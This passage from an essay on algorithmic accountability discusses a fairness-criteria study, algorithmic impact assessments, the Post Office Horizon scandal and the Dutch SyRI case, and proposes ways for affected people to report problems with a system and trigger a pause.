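The people who eat the food did not take part. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers reasoned that these recipients knew little about how the deliveries worked, so pantry employees represented them. All but one of the participants were white. Each session took an hour or more, and eight people dropped out. Such gaps in representation are common because the people with the most at stake are often the hardest to reach and have the least time to spare.

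Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes a tool that the charity's dispatchers now use, which grew out of work with Lee and another researcher. It removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then favours those that are nearby or have not received a donation recently. The description mentions no votes by stakeholders. The tool also leaves out data on food insecurity, because not every area collects it and partners in areas without it would lose out. That is a sensible technical reason, but local need was one of the factors participants had wanted included. Like Kenya's institute in the joint tests of AI agents, the participants helped with the design but did not control what ran.

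### Can people without training write a usable criterion?

Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, tested an objection officials often raise, that the public lacks the expertise to choose measures. They gave 18 people with no AI training a model that sorts loan applicants into good and bad credit risks. In sessions of about 95 minutes, the participants described what fairness meant to them and then, with help from the researchers and software, turned their ideas into criteria a computer could check.

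The participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen applied standard measures directly, but 13 of these concerned characteristics that the law does not protect. One participant, for instance, wanted unskilled workers with good credit to have the same chance of approval as everyone else with good credit. Eight criteria combined standard measures, six used new measures of outcomes, and 18 concerned how the model reached its decisions. Experts using this dataset commonly check age, sex and foreign worker status, so an assessment limited to those would have missed much of what the participants cared about.

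The study also shows that expertise is still needed to match criteria to aims. Ten of the criteria only barred the model from using certain information, such as an applicant's sex. Smart Check's pilot showed that a model can treat groups differently without using the characteristic that defines them. Someone who wants equal treatment for women may therefore need a different criterion from the one they first write, and an expert can point this out without choosing the aim for them.

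Luo and colleagues recruited a small group through a university, and no bank changed its lending as a result. Their study is good evidence that lay people can write criteria that differ from the standard ones, but it did not test whether using those criteria leaves borrowers better off. Testing that would require running systems with and without participation side by side, as *The Right to AI* proposes. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) describes most participatory efforts so far as limited in scope.

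### Impact assessments and the harms they can miss

An algorithmic impact assessment is a document in which an organisation sets out whom a system could affect, what could go wrong and what it will do about it, usually before it starts using the system. Canada's federal government has required one for its automated decision systems since 2020. Departments answer a scored questionnaire, and systems with higher scores need stricter safeguards. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires public bodies and some companies to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights. Its preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups, but the Act does not require it.

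In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues compared the history of impact assessments in other fields with proposals for algorithms. They distinguish a harm, which a person experiences, from an "impact", a proxy that an organisation chooses to measure so that it can evaluate and manage the harm. They found a distinct risk that organisations will choose impacts that fit their own metrics but are too far removed from what people suffer. Their evidence comes from history and proposals, so it does not show how often this happens.

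In the invented city, measured impact could easily improve while more households are put at risk of eviction. Suppose the assessment measures impact as the number of honest households that the tool sends for a check, which is 700. The vendor adjusts the tool and the number falls to 600, a 14% improvement. But if the adjusted tool selects more of the poorer households, the share who are behind on their rent might rise from 10% of the 700 to 20% of the 600. The number of households for whom a three-week delay could mean eviction would then have risen from 70 to 120.

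A claimant would probably have told the city to count missed rent. Asking claimants to name the harms before anyone chooses the measures would reduce the risk of overlooking such harms. So would contacting a sample of claimants afterwards to find out how the check had affected them. Neither step needs much technical knowledge.

### Horizon: reports that nobody had to answer

The British Post Office, a state-owned company, began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who run most branches as independent businesses, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much money each branch should hold. When a branch had less, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible for the difference. It also investigated and prosecuted sub-postmasters itself.

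Many subpostmasters reported that the shortfalls made no sense, and they were well placed to notice because they knew what had gone through their tills. In July 2025 the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry published the first volume of its final report. Its chairman, Wyn Williams, found that bugs in the second version of Horizon had shown illusory gains and losses, and that some Fujitsu and Post Office employees knew this. RTÉ reported that senior people at the Post Office also knew the first version could make errors, but that the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" when it prosecuted.

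Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* counts more than 700 convictions secured by the Post Office between 2000 and 2015. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* puts the number of people wrongly convicted at around 1,000, which probably includes cases brought by other prosecutors. The inquiry found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

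Many people could see Horizon's errors as they happened and had good reason to report them, which was not true of Michigan's fraud system. But their reports went to Fujitsu and the Post Office, which both stood to lose if the reports were true. Fujitsu had a contract and a reputation to protect. The Post Office relied on Horizon for its accounts and for its claims against sub-postmasters, and admitting one fault could have called every earlier conviction into question.

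English law made sub-postmasters' reports about Horizon easier to dismiss. The UK government's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* explains that courts presume a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until shortly before the first Horizon prosecutions, prosecutors had to show that the computer was working properly. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office had argued for dropping that requirement. Once it was dropped, a sub-postmaster who blamed Horizon needed evidence of a fault, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

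The presumption is weaker than it sounds, even for a reliable system. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every week, or 624,000 times a year in total, and the software gets 99.99% of the balances right. It would still produce about 62 false results a year. If these all appeared as shortfalls, and theft caused another 60, about half of all shortfalls would be false. A court that heard only that the system was 99.99% accurate would convict many innocent people.

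Ministers have argued that the presumption was not the main cause of the convictions. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the government blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says a new rule could not stop a party from misleading a court. A rule requiring prosecutors to prove reliability would not prevent deception, but it would make them produce some evidence, which the defence could then test. Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

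Sub-postmasters finally got an answer by organising. After 555 of them sued the Post Office, the High Court ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. Their joint case showed a pattern in what had looked like individual grievances. People who share a system can set up their own way to report problems much earlier. Low-paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, use a tool called Turkopticon to rate the people who hire them. The ratings warn other workers but cannot make an employer reply.

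To help sub-postmasters in the Horizon case, a reporting system would have needed more than a telephone line. Someone independent of the owner and the supplier would have had to receive the reports, see the technical records and publish the number of reports. The owner would also have had to suspend demands for money until it had answered. A dishonest sub-postmaster could have blamed the computer too, but an investigator with access to the records could have rejected false reports. Employing that investigator would have cost far less than 15 years of wrongful convictions.

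### The power to stop

Courts can give affected people a say that the organisation running a system denied them. From 2014 the Dutch government used a secret system called SyRI, which combined personal data from many databases to look for possible welfare fraud. The government went ahead despite serious objections from the national data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) describes how civil rights activists challenged the system in court and won. The ruling came about six years after the system started, and few benefit recipients could have paid for the case themselves.

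Giving affected people a direct veto would be faster but harder to defend, because they want different things and those content with an existing system could block a better one. If the patients who stood to lose their places in the American health programme had held a veto, the old ranking might have stayed in place. Taxpayers also have a legitimate interest in whether a city catches fraud.

A power to pause the system and force a public vote avoids much of this difficulty. Amsterdam's elected councillors first heard about Smart Check in the month the pilot was due to begin, a year after the Participation Council had advised the city to stop. If that advice had automatically triggered a vote by the councillors, they could still have approved the pilot after hearing the objections, and voters would have known whom to hold responsible.

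Before the invented city buys the tool, claimants and councillors could agree on a trigger for pausing it, such as sending more than 900 honest households for a check in a year. When the factory closed and 5,000 more people applied, the tool wrongly flagged about 1,070 households, which would be enough to pause it. The agency would have that number from checks its officers make anyway, and the tool would stay off until the councillors voted to turn it back on.
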